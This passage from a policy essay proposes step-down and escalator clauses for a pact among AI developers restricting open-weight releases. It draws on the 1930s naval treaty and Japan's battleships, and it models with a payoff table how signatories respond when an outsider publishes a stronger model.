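An AI pact could include a similar *step-down clause*, which replaces a strict limit with a looser one if a named party refuses to join. If all eight developers signed, they would follow the six-month rule. If Moonshot refused, the other seven would promise only not to publish anything better than Moonshot's best open model. They would give up little by promising this, and it would stop them from shrinking the lag further. But Moonshot would have less reason to sign if it knew that refusing would not free its rivals from all limits.

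The naval treaty also had an *escalator clause*, which let members exceed the limits if an outsider did so first. A member had to tell the others how far it intended to go and why, then consult them on keeping the increase as small as possible. After three months it could proceed.

Members used the clause in 1938, after reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. In March, Japan's ambassador privately asked what assurances would satisfy them. Britain's Foreign Office wanted Japan to state that it was building no such ships and to give maximum sizes for its ships and guns, according to a telegram from the American chargé in London (*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). France had been unable to confirm the reports and warned about the consequences of departing from the treaty for the first time. Japan would not give the assurances, so Britain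 treated the reports as substantially correct. Japanese naval circles replied that a weaker navy needed secrecy and that Japan would now have to build bigger ships, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Japan had in fact started building the first *Yamato*-class battleship, of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

On 30 June the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The navy minister told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit, but this was the lowest all three could agree on. He said Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would too (Hansard (1938)). As a final safeguard, the treaty allowed suspension in wartime. Britain suspended all its obligations under this clause on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany (State Department (1939)).

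The escalator clause replaced a broken limit with a higher one when there might otherwise have been none. But the members set the new limit without knowing how large Japan's ships were. Signatories of an AI pact would know more, since a tester can download an outsider's model and measure it. They would also need to move faster. Three months is short compared with the years it takes to build a battleship, but longer than the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models.

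### When an outsider publishes a better model

Suppose a review set the pact's limit at 60 when the best closed model scored 80. The top closed score then rises by 2.5 points a month, reaching 90 four months later. The four signatories that make open-weight models have unpublished ones that score up to 85. An outsider then publishes a model that scores 70.

The table compares three responses, using the earlier example of a government that waits two months for access and loses 5 units from the limits it accepts. It also assumes that developers with equally good open models share a market worth 12 units a year.

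| Response | Best open model | Open lag | Government's net gain from the bargain | Outsider's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the pact | 85 | 2 months | −3 | Close to 0 |
| Raise the limit to 70 | 70 | 8 months | 3 | 2.4 |
| Hold the limit at 60 | 70 | 8 months | 3 | 12 |

None of the responses can restore the 12-month lag and the government's 7-unit lead that existed before the release. Ending the pact would hurt the outsider most, because the signatories' better models would take its customers. But it would also destroy the bargain, so the outsider may doubt that the signatories would carry out a threat to end the pact.

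Keeping the limit at 60 gives no more protection than raising it to 70, but it leaves the outsider with the whole market, so the signatories would soon want to leave. Raising the limit is the best of the three options, provided that signatories only match the outsider's model, because exceeding it would let the limit drift upwards.

Matching also removes most of the reward for staying out. If the outsider had joined, five developers would have shared the market, earning 2.4 units a year each. By staying out, it still earns 2.4 a year, plus whatever extra it makes before the others catch up. If catching up takes a month, that extra is less than one unit per release. A holdout that publishes its weights out of conviction, or with state money, would keep publishing anyway.

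The signatories should wait for the tester's result before they raise the limit, because developers' own scores can be too high. If the outsider's model really scored 62 and the signatories responded by publishing at 70, they would themselves cut the lag from about 11 months to 8. Two weeks should be enough to test a model that anyone can download. The signatories should raise only the general limit. A model that scores 70 overall may be poor at hacking, so its release would not justify relaxing a separate limit on cyber skills.

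The same response would suit a breach by a signatory. The sample pledge pauses the other companies' duties when one company breaks it, and that pause should let them match the published model but not exceed it. The company that broke the pledge should lose its deposit and its computing power, or it would profit from its head start.

A company that wants to leave openly should have to give notice, as the naval powers did, and keep withholding weights during the notice period. Otherwise it could finish a strong model while its rivals withheld their weights, then leave and publish its own on the same day.
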